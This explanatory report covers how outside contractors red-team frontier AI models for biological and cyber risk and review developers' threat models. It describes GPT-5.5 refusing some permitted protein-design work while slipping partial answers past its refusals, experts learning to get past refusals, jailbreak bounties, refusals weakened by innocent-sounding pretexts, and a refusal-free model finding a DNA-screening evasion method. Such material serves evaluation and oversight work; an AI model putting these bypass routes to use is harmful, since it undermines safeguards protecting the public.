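# Biosecurity and cybersecurity firms hired to review AI developers' threat models

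## What these firms are asked to judge

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, hire outside specialists to find out whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Much of this work is testing done before the public can use a model. The developer then publishes some account of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that reports its tests and safety findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, includes results on chemical and biological weapons and on automated AI research.

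Contracted reviewers are firms or nonprofits that a developer engages, with or without a fee, to test its models or criticise its reasoning about risk. Consultancies such as Deloitte provide biosecurity staff from a much larger advisory business. Security companies such as Irregular test how well models can hack, and their venture investors expect them to grow. Nonprofits such as SecureBio use philanthropic grants to build and run biological tests.

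That reasoning starts from a threat model, which is an explicit account of who could cause harm with an AI system, by what steps, and where the system would help them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, describes threat models more briefly as "the specific ways that models might pose threats".

### The parts of a threat model

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report, which argues, threat model by threat model, how much risk its models pose. The February 2026 *Risk Report* contains a full example, covering known chemical and biological weapons. In it, a person or small group of modest means wants to kill many people and must obtain or make an agent, then release it. Anthropic expects the biological version to take months. A good enough model could raise a novice's knowledge to the level of an expert's. Because the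 project is long, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, and it designs its safeguards around that assumption. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, automatic filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. To indicate the possible scale of harm, Anthropic points to the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost. It ranks chemical weapons lower because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach that scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

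Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on such an account for a narrower case, a lone attacker who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He split the case into six quantities and estimated each one twice, once without AI help and once with a future AI system that coaches people through both laboratory work and attack planning. His estimates for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering follow.

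| Quantity | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People of this type | about 20 million | about 20 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | about 1% | about 11% |
| Share whom someone would still catch or stop | about 33% | about 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | about 0.03 per million | about 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack takes off into an epidemic | about 20% | about 20% |
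| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Only two rows change. Across all the groups he considered, including biology PhDs and everyone else, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the higher probability is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. So people can agree on every step of a threat model and still disagree a great deal about the danger.

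A cyber threat model has the same parts. For example, it might describe an extortion gang of middling skill that wants to shut down a group of hospitals and charge for restoring their systems. The gang has a little money, some rented servers and plenty of time. It must find a weakness, get in, spread between machines unnoticed, and lock the data. An AI system might help most with finding the weakness and writing code to exploit it, since people who can do that are scarce and expensive. As safeguards, the developer can refuse requests and close accounts, and the hospitals can patch their software and keep backups. The harm ranges from cancelled operations to deaths.

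How much of the defence falls to hospitals affects how developers rank biological weapons against cyber attacks. Anthropic says it puts biology first partly because robust defences are harder to build against biological weapons than against cyber attacks. The table of thresholds in its policy has rows for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyber attacks, so a cyber firm's findings have no threshold of their own there.

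### From threat model to risk rating

Before a threat model can yield a rating, the developer has to pick a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, abbreviated CB-1 and CB-2 in *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's digest of one of the company's system cards. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

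The firms also review tests, which mainly measure uplift, the extra success a person has at a harmful task with the AI system compared with the same person without it. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time twice, so trials compare groups. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic's February figures, the internet group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times) and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). Opus 4 stayed under the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set, and every participant still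 had critical failures, but Anthropic put its enhanced protections on the model anyway because it could no longer rule out the danger.

In red teaming, experts act as adversaries to find out what harmful help a model will give. Deloitte staff spent three days red teaming Opus 4. They noted substantially increased risk in parts of the weapons pathway, but also errors that would still stop many real attackers.

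By February 2026, Anthropic had repeated neither exercise on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The company kept the expensive trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt and relied on automated tests for the rest. On two long virology tasks, its better-protected models scored 0.89 and 0.91, above a cutoff of 0.8. Anthropic conceded that these models might meet the threshold for known weapons. The argument for safety then depended mostly on the safeguards: the filters, a bounty of up to $45,000 for anyone who found a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the filters across a whole subject), vetting of customers who work without filters, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

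For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic listed only continued monitoring as a mitigation, and its rating of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" depended on the claim that the model was not capable enough. A reviewer has to know which claim each rating depends on, because news that Opus 4.6 was better at biology than anyone had thought would have changed the rating for novel weapons a great deal and the one for known weapons very little.

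### Where an outsider can object

The threat model may leave out an actor or a route. Righetti's leaves out anthrax and state programmes, which he says need separate analysis. Anthropic's assumption about weeks of questioning may also leave out a route, because someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and says it would then have less confidence in the safeguards. Outside biology, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out a gap that no test score would have exposed. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial speeding-up of AI research before its full automation.

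The threshold may be in the wrong place. In February, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. The company rewrote it in May, explaining that the new version would better track the threat model of concern (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in its August risk report, the company concedes that its models may give significant uplift to relevant actors but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The rewrite probably did make the threshold harder to meet on the main point, how much a model helps threat actors, but the definition of harm became broader. The February text was about damage far beyond COVID-19, while a footnote in the July text includes weapons with consequences comparable to it. Whether the threshold is now in the right place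 depends on judgements about attackers and pandemics, which an outside biosecurity expert might be able to inform.

A test may fail to measure the real-world step it stands for. A written plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory, and experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skills that written protocols leave out. Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures. It found no uplift from Claude, but the internet-only participants also did surprisingly well, which suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many assume. Eight people are too few to settle the question, so tests based on written plans could still exaggerate the danger, or could miss the help a model gives when an experiment goes wrong. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe an effort to narrow this gap by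 testing whether a model expands what someone could do with harmful intent, as well as whether it knows biology.

A developer may also overrate a safeguard. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the newer document, recounts that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and that the known-weapons rating worsened as a result, though to no higher than "low". The Next Web put the number of contractor chats without the biological filters at 133 million. The people who ran the uplift trials could hardly have caught the gap, because they were deliberately using a version of Claude without safeguards, and a test of what a model can do doesn't show whether its filters are on everywhere else.

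### Building, testing and judging

People use "external review" for three quite different jobs: helping to build the threat model or its tests, running tests on a model, and judging whether the developer's finished argument supports its conclusion.

Anthropic's February document shows that firms advising on its threat model also worked on its tests. Deloitte and SecureBio advised on the threat model for known weapons and, with another contractor, Signature Science, helped develop the virology tasks. Deloitte also graded the uplift trial, supplied red teamers and designed a harder trial for PhD-level experts. If Anthropic then asked Deloitte to judge the whole argument, Deloitte would be reviewing work it had helped produce, which is called self-review.

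Anthropic wants outside reviewers to address whether the risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and why, and what would reduce the risk further. It calls the practice an experiment and says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. It makes a full review compulsory only when a report includes a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions hide information that an outside researcher would need. A biological risk argument can be published without meeting either condition. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has had the power to request a review since April 2026, but thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not use it for the August report.

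A firm can test a developer's models for years without anyone asking whether it agrees with the developer's conclusions. Its name in a system card is evidence that it did some work on the model. Readers can easily mistake its name for an endorsement of the rating, even though the firm may never have seen the argument behind that rating.

### What a mild verdict can mean

An adverse verdict is a reviewer's statement that a threat model or risk argument is inadequate or does not support its conclusion. A reviewer may publish a milder verdict because it agrees with the developer, because it missed a flaw, or because it saw the flaw and was reluctant to say so, and only the last reason involves incentives.

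Even critics whom nobody hired agree with developers fairly often. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 likely falls short of CB-2, but warned that the same level of evaluation would likely be too shallow for more powerful models. Reviewers can also make honest mistakes. Anthropic itself overlooked the gap in its filters for eleven months, so a reviewer who trusted the company's description of them would have been wrong, but not because of timidity.

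Reluctance to disagree is much harder to detect, because a reviewer who holds back can publish the same paragraph as one who agrees. Evidence of it has to come from drafts, from reviewers with different stakes who looked at the same argument, or from fields where the truth came out later and someone could check who had kept quiet. Better access and more time would help a reviewer who missed something, but not one who is worried about the next contract.

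## Biosecurity contractors, from Gryphon Scientific to SecureBio

Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy that had advised governments and companies on biological risk for almost twenty years, began working for AI developers in February 2023. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, described the work that December in a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on the dangers of AI. He said Gryphon red teamed models, wrote tests that developers could rerun on later models, ran controlled experiments and developed biosecurity policies (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023).

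He mentioned makers of both leading and niche models but named only Anthropic. OpenAI itself named Gryphon in January 2024, when it published a study the two had done together. The early testing described in Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is probably Gryphon's work too, since the dates and methods match, but Anthropic credits only "top biosecurity experts".

### Red teaming for Anthropic in 2023

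Anthropic and its experts first agreed on a threat model: which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurately and how often the model would have to answer to pose a threat. Frequency matters because an attacker needs many correct pieces of information in a row. The experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months with Anthropic's model, using a secure interface without the monitoring that covers ordinary users. They learned to get past its refusals and judged its answers, and the project produced scored tests that Anthropic could repeat.

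Casagrande says his staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would be missing at each stage, from choosing a biological agent to using it. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time and a few critical ones nearly always.

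Gryphon and the developers also tracked the trend by putting more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the mistakes would probably fade in the next generation, and added that if Gryphon had done its study a year earlier, it would probably have called the risk low. Any contractor's verdict from this period could therefore have been right about the model reviewed but out of date within months.

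Anthropic reached a similar view, that the danger was small but growing fast and might become real within two to three years. It put its enhanced protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, just under two years later.

Gryphon contributed more directly to the threat model in a separate project for Anthropic, holding workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. They mapped the kinds of misuse that a future model might make easier and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. Their list went beyond weapons meant to kill large numbers of people to include damage to ecosystems, disruption of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the reconstruction of information removed from sensitive papers. Casagrande wanted the list to stop developers from taking too narrow a view of safety.

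Gryphon helped build the threat model and then tested the AI model, but it did not evaluate a finished argument about risk. Casagrande's public opinions are about the models and the industry. He was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models already were, and encouraged by how much attention the leading companies were paying to the problem.

In his statement, he also mentions an experiment that the think tank RAND ran with Gryphon. Several teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. A 2024 study by Mouton and colleagues is probably the finished version of this work. According to OpenAI's later summary, they concluded that language models did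 not yet increase access to information. If it is the same work, Gryphon's early public account was more worrying than the final paper.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

Casagrande called the lack of any large comparison a major shortcoming of the work so far. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) attempted one with 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned to GPT-4 got a research version that answers dangerous questions without refusing, while the students got the ordinary version.

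Gryphon designed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and chose a different agent and process for each so that nobody could assemble the answers into a weapon. It trained the participants, handled the ethics review and wrote the marking schemes. One of its virologists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second outside expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI checked them again with an automatic grader.

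Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' mean accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. GPT-4 didn't make either group faster, and OpenAI found no trend towards more innovative answers. OpenAI described the overall effect as at most a mild uplift, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

OpenAI compared the groups on many measures, which made it more likely that some difference would look significant by chance. It therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons and so requires stronger evidence for each. In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy. With 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also points out that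 researchers designed these statistical methods to avoid false alarms, whereas in a test for dangerous abilities a missed danger is probably the worse mistake. The students' smaller gain may also be partly due to GPT-4's safeguards, since OpenAI noticed students spending a good deal of time trying to get around them.

Gryphon built this test and helped run it. It also had some part in interpreting the results, because Casagrande is one of the thirteen authors. They make two points about the threat model, that information alone is not enough to make a biological weapon and that nobody yet knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Both points are sensible, but Casagrande made them as a co-author with his client, so they are not an outside opinion on OpenAI's reasoning.

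OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small, cheap one, as High for biological and chemical risk. High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The next level, Critical, means that a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI reports that the models exceeded its indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High and on none of three tests for Critical. It calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies could still change it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a model specialised in the life sciences, gives that model the same rating.

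One of those four tests is Gryphon's. It consists of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, which is what an expert panel's most common answers scored. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the family, scored 84.1% with every refusal counted as correct. The earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65% without that convention and 83.8% with it, so how refusals are counted can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI thinks the test may now be too easy for models.

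### Gryphon becomes part of Deloitte

Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April that its consulting arm had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join it. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024). Deloitte presented the purchase mainly as a way to serve federal health agencies and listed AI safety as one of Gryphon's strengths.

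Deloitte then graded the written plans in Anthropic's uplift trial, work similar to what Gryphon had done for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had only eight to ten people each and that Anthropic recruited them through two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor. Claude Opus 4 had stayed under Anthropic's threshold by a margin that was narrow for groups that small. The institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies on safety, credited Anthropic with one human trial and the other six companies on its list, including OpenAI, with none. OpenAI's GPT-4 study was by then eighteen months old.

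Graders who judge trial participants' plans against a marking scheme have little room to say whether the trial tests the right thing. Red teamers have more freedom, and they don't always agree. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports mixed conclusions from the unnamed outside experts who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others thought the model's plans still contained too many critical failures for an attack to succeed. Anthropic, rather than the experts, weighed these opinions together with its trials and concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice, which may well have been right.

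### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio has become the most visible tester of AI models in biology. It writes difficult questions and tasks, collects scores from human experts for comparison, and runs the tests on models, often before release. Its scientists also question some models at length, and SecureBio then reports its findings to the developer and often to the public. Mueller and Donoughe say it licenses its tests to several leading developers, who can then also run them themselves.

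SecureBio's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it published in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The questions concern practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed, and many include an image. Virologists with PhDs wrote and reviewed the questions, choosing methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses and leaving out openly hazardous material.

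Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing by coin toss would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. The 36 expert virologists who set the human baseline averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, with access to the internet.

Models passed the expert baseline early. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from below it to comfortably above it within a year. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in the first published results and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. A year later, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a version of GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test, and then 53.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

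Scores from different documents are only roughly comparable, even though they are reported to one decimal place. OpenAI reports 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own run and describes a set of 350 questions, while SecureBio describes 322. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model, puts the full test at 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only remainder. These are evidently different versions or subsets of the test, so a gap of two or three points between one developer's card and another's may mean nothing.

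The test matters because developers rely on it widely. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT was among the three most common sets. OpenAI uses a VCT score of 31%, taken from the performance of the better experts, as one of its indicators for a High rating.

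SecureBio wrote the VCT as a test and offered no opinion on any developer's threat model. But the test's subject reflects an assumption that a lack of practical laboratory know-how stops most would-be attackers. OpenAI makes the same assumption when it calls such know-how one of the main bottlenecks. If the assumption is wrong, a high VCT score exaggerates the danger. Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody knows how test scores translate into real-world risk, and they made that question a priority for 2026.

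### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

A pre-release assessment combines these tests with hands-on work. SecureBio had access to two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological filters so the assessors could see what the model itself would do, but the model could still refuse requests because OpenAI had trained it to.

SecureBio ran four sets of questions on the newer version, with reasoning effort set very high. One was the VCT, and the others covered ordinary molecular biology methods, laboratory work on especially worrying pathogens, and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio also set the model longer tasks that involve using software, writing code for a laboratory robot and designing proteins. The model beat essentially every human expert on the question sets. It did well on the longer tasks but did not surpass the best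 existing models, and it refused the protein work so often that SecureBio could conclude little from it.

In those refusals, the model would offer a safer alternative and then give enough detail about it to satisfy much of the original request. On one task about getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, it fully or partly refused 23% of the time but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. A developer that counted refusals by their opening words would have missed these partial answers.

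Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. They found that the model tended to discuss concepts freely but hold back practical detail. SecureBio inferred that this probably limits how much the model can help novices, but that it may still help experienced people, for instance by pointing them to the hard part of a project. An innocent-sounding explanation sometimes weakened the refusals. The team acknowledged that it did not make a serious attempt at jailbreaking.

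SecureBio came closer to addressing the threat model when it wrote that GPT-5.5's potential to help expert actors plan remained "a critical biosecurity consideration". OpenAI's ratings depend on the distinction between novices and experts, with High covering novices and known threats and Critical covering experts and new threats. SecureBio ran tests and commented on who might benefit, but it did not say whether GPT-5.5 belonged in either category or whether OpenAI had drawn the line between them in the right place.

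### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, before OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026. The filters were again off, and this time SecureBio also had access to a "railfree" version, which lacks the trained refusals as well. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes results for both that version and the one OpenAI expected to launch.

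The table compares the question sets. The GPT-5.6 scores come from OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings and are for the strongest configuration on each test. The GPT-5.5 scores are for one unfinished version, so part of each gain may reflect how SecureBio ran the test.

| SecureBio's test | What it covers | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | 53.5% |
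| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge | 53.2% | 68.3% |

The large jump on World-Class Bio shrinks to about nine points when measured against OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.5, which is 59.7%, presumably for a later version or a different set-up. Gains on longer tasks were smaller still. When SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, the same as GPT-5.5. The railfree version reached 85%.

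The railfree version also set a record on a task about evading DNA screening. SecureBio reports that this version reliably found a method, though one already known to experts and inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task outright. Having both versions let SecureBio assess the model's capabilities separately from its refusals, which had been impossible in much of the GPT-5.5 work.

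SecureBio's experts found that the model gave meaningful help even to specialists, though it still needed a human's judgement. OpenAI paraphrases this finding at least as strongly in the system card, describing "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience. OpenAI still rated the model below Critical, based on its own three tests of biological design. SecureBio neither endorses nor disputes that rating in its post.

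After the limited release, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, which OpenAI had called its most robust yet. SecureBio used its BioTIER prompts, some of which it believes a model should answer and others refuse. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best systems.

OpenAI could reply that a single answered prompt is not a successful attack, because its threat model treats severe harm as a chain of successful steps, with barriers at several of them. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, which separate prompts can't test, and it may disagree with SecureBio about which prompts deserve a refusal. But other developers' systems did much better on the same prompts, so the test's difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Although the safeguard did poorly, SecureBio put the two figures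 next to each other without concluding whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

The summary of capability tests in OpenAI's system card omits the refusal figure, so its readers would need SecureBio's own post to find it. This is a practical reason to let contractors publish separately, as SecureBio's rules provide.

### Helping to build the safeguards

Besides tests, SecureBio gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe, who report that these directly influenced the design of several leading models. Developers use such lists to filter a model's training text so that the model doesn't learn dangerous information. SecureBio also contributed to work on preventing jailbreaks.

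This work is probably valuable, and few organisations could do it as well, but it raises the problem of self-review. If SecureBio chose the topics that a developer filtered out, and later tests that model with prompts chosen by similar reasoning, both the filter and the test could miss a topic that its experts overlooked. The 66% result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that SecureBio will publish an unflattering number about a client's safeguards, but it can't reveal this kind of blind spot, which another group of experts would have to look for.

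### Tests built with Anthropic

Anthropic reused the long virology tasks from SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science to assess a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, another page of hugobowne's digest. In these tasks, a model must work through the whole process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen instead of answering separate questions about it. SecureBio also provided the VCT and a DNA screening task for that assessment.

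All of this work involved building tests. Deloitte and SecureBio also advised Anthropic on its threat model, so they could influence both how Anthropic described the danger and how it measured that danger. Their comments on the threat model went to Anthropic, and the public sees only the final version. SecureBio has since also reviewed the finished argument in an Anthropic risk report.

The question these tests were meant to answer is largely settled. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its newest models, as having CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI rates even its smallest GPT-5.6 model as High. Another excellent score on laboratory troubleshooting would change neither rating. It is still unclear whether models can help experts create new weapons, and the tests for this are much weaker. Mueller and Donoughe say that help for the very best experts is the hardest thing of all to measure.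 One reason is that an assessor needs people good enough to recognise when a model has improved on what they could do alone.

Other developers use other firms. xAI names LatchBio among the outside evaluators whose work complements its own biological testing of Grok.

### A test that starts from the attacker

Two smaller American contractors, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, took a different approach, mapping everything a bacterial attack would require and then writing questions for each part. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing tests treat all attackers as equally able, ignore steps that aren't biological, and mostly check whether a model is right instead of whether it is more useful than a search engine. The contractors' 1,010 prompts therefore cover matters such as choosing a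 target and avoiding detection as well as laboratory work. They kept only prompts that could not easily be answered with ordinary search tools.

They tried the prompts on an openly available model, which they leave unnamed because it refused so little. It declined about 8% of the prompts, though they had expected a safe model to decline most of them, even with tricks to get around refusals. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated the answers. On ten-point scales, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger to the public. About 10% of answers crossed the stricter threshold on all three scales together, and 1% crossed the more lenient one. The overall grade was B+ or A-, depending on how cautious the user wants to be.

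The paper's combined risk score has two parts, each worth up to 50 points. The first is the danger rating times five, and the second is accuracy times completeness, divided by two. The paper then adjusts the score for novelty, refusals and whether a user would believe the answer. The printed formula multiplies the two parts, which would allow scores in the thousands. This is probably a misprint, because the reported average of 33 and the thresholds of 55 and 70 make sense only if the parts are added.

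A second, more important discrepancy involves one of the three measures behind the overall grade, which counts an answer as worrying if it is either dangerous, or both accurate and complete. Ackerman and colleagues report 47.6% for the whole set at the stricter threshold, and a grade of C. In their breakdown by stage of attack, the same measure is above 75% in all nine stages and earns an F each time. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so one of the calculations is wrong. The stage figures seem to count accuracy without requiring completeness.

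Nemesys and Frontier Design Group name no developer as a client for this pilot and had no developer's risk argument to assess. They built their own threat model, wrote the test and ran it. They suggest a developer could rerun the test before each release and refuse to ship a model whose stricter grade fell to C or below. The unnamed model would pass under that rule with its overall grade of B+, but the stage-by-stage figures would give it an F in one of the three components.

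## Cybersecurity contractors and the tests they run

Companies hire offensive-security consultancies to attack their systems. The consultancies' main service is the penetration test, in which they try to break in with the client's permission and then report how they got in. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what the two sides normally agree on beforehand: the targets, the systems that are off limits, the login details the testers may use, when they must stop, what they must do if they come across live data, and what happens to the evidence afterwards.

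The client in a penetration test usually wants to know about its weaknesses, because it would be the victim of a real attack. Its engineers can also check the findings by repeating the consultants' steps. Neither is true when a consultancy judges an AI developer's cyber threat model. The likely victims are hospitals and companies that may never have dealt with the developer, and the main question is what strangers would do with the AI model, which engineers can't reproduce. Responding to a finding that the danger is greater than the developer thought would take the developer's time or money and mostly protect other people.

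Most of what contractors do for AI developers falls between penetration testing and reviewing a threat model. They build a simulated company network, let the model attack it and score the result. This takes a penetration tester's skills, but the client's product is the attacker instead of the target, and the score measures only what the model can do. OpenAI says it asks outside laboratories to apply their own methods and reach "a claim or assessment related to a particular frontier capability". A threat model also needs estimates of how many people would attack, how well their targets could defend themselves and how much damage would follow. A contractor asked only to assess a capability has no reason to comment on those estimates.

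### Irregular

The best-documented contractor in this field is Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, a Tel Aviv company that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded it in 2023, and it had roughly 45 employees by August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment, often without internet access, and should do whatever it takes to reach a goal. Sometimes the goal is impossible, and Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. Other times, it scores how effectively the model hacks its target. Irregular then recommends safeguards to the developer.

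Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August 2026 after some of the company's tests went wrong, gives more detail. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one comparison model, usually within 48 to 72 hours. That is enough time for automated tests but leaves little for questioning a developer's assumptions about attackers.

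One of Irregular's tests involved a malicious employee using a model to get sensitive data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company, simulated its network and gave the model a series of steps, ending with taking the data and trying to avoid detection. Irregular says that both its clients and its own threat-modelling staff had identified this kind of insider as an important risk. It therefore has some say in which attackers developers worry about, so if it reviewed a developer's list of attackers, it would partly be reviewing its own work.

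### From a challenge to OpenAI's rating

Irregular's section in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) covers two sets of challenges. The "atomic" set tests one skill at a time. GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 98% at simulated network attacks, 92% at finding and exploiting software flaws, and 54% at evading detection. It solved every atomic challenge at least once, including three that GPT-5.4 had not solved.

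The other set, CyScenarioBench, has longer scenarios that require several skills in sequence. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11, up from 5 for GPT-5.4, and its average success rate was 26%, up from 9%. "Solved" must mean that the model succeeded at least once, since 7 of 11 is far more than 26%. If the average covers all 11 scenarios, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 41% of the time on the ones it solved, and GPT-5.4 about 20%.

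The threat model determines which of these figures matters. An extortion gang that can try hundreds of poorly defended companies needs only an occasional success. An attacker with a single target, who would lose access at the first alarm, needs the model to work the first time, so the 54% for evasion may matter most. Irregular also found that each success on CyScenarioBench cost 2.7 times less than with GPT-5.4. The success rate nearly tripled, so most of the saving probably came from fewer failed attempts. Cheaper successes help the gang much more than they help the attacker with one target.

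Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 gives significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled hackers and can help even highly skilled ones. It thought the model might remove some of the bottlenecks that keep cyber attacks from growing in scale, but that its use in the real world was limited by weak operational security, meaning the precautions attackers take to avoid discovery. Irregular inferred the uplift from what the model did by itself. It describes no trial comparing people with and without the model, like the biological trials. The inference is reasonable, since a person needs less skill to direct a model that can finish the job alone, but a novice might still fail to set up an attack or to notice that it had gone wrong.

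OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 was High in cybersecurity but below Critical. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

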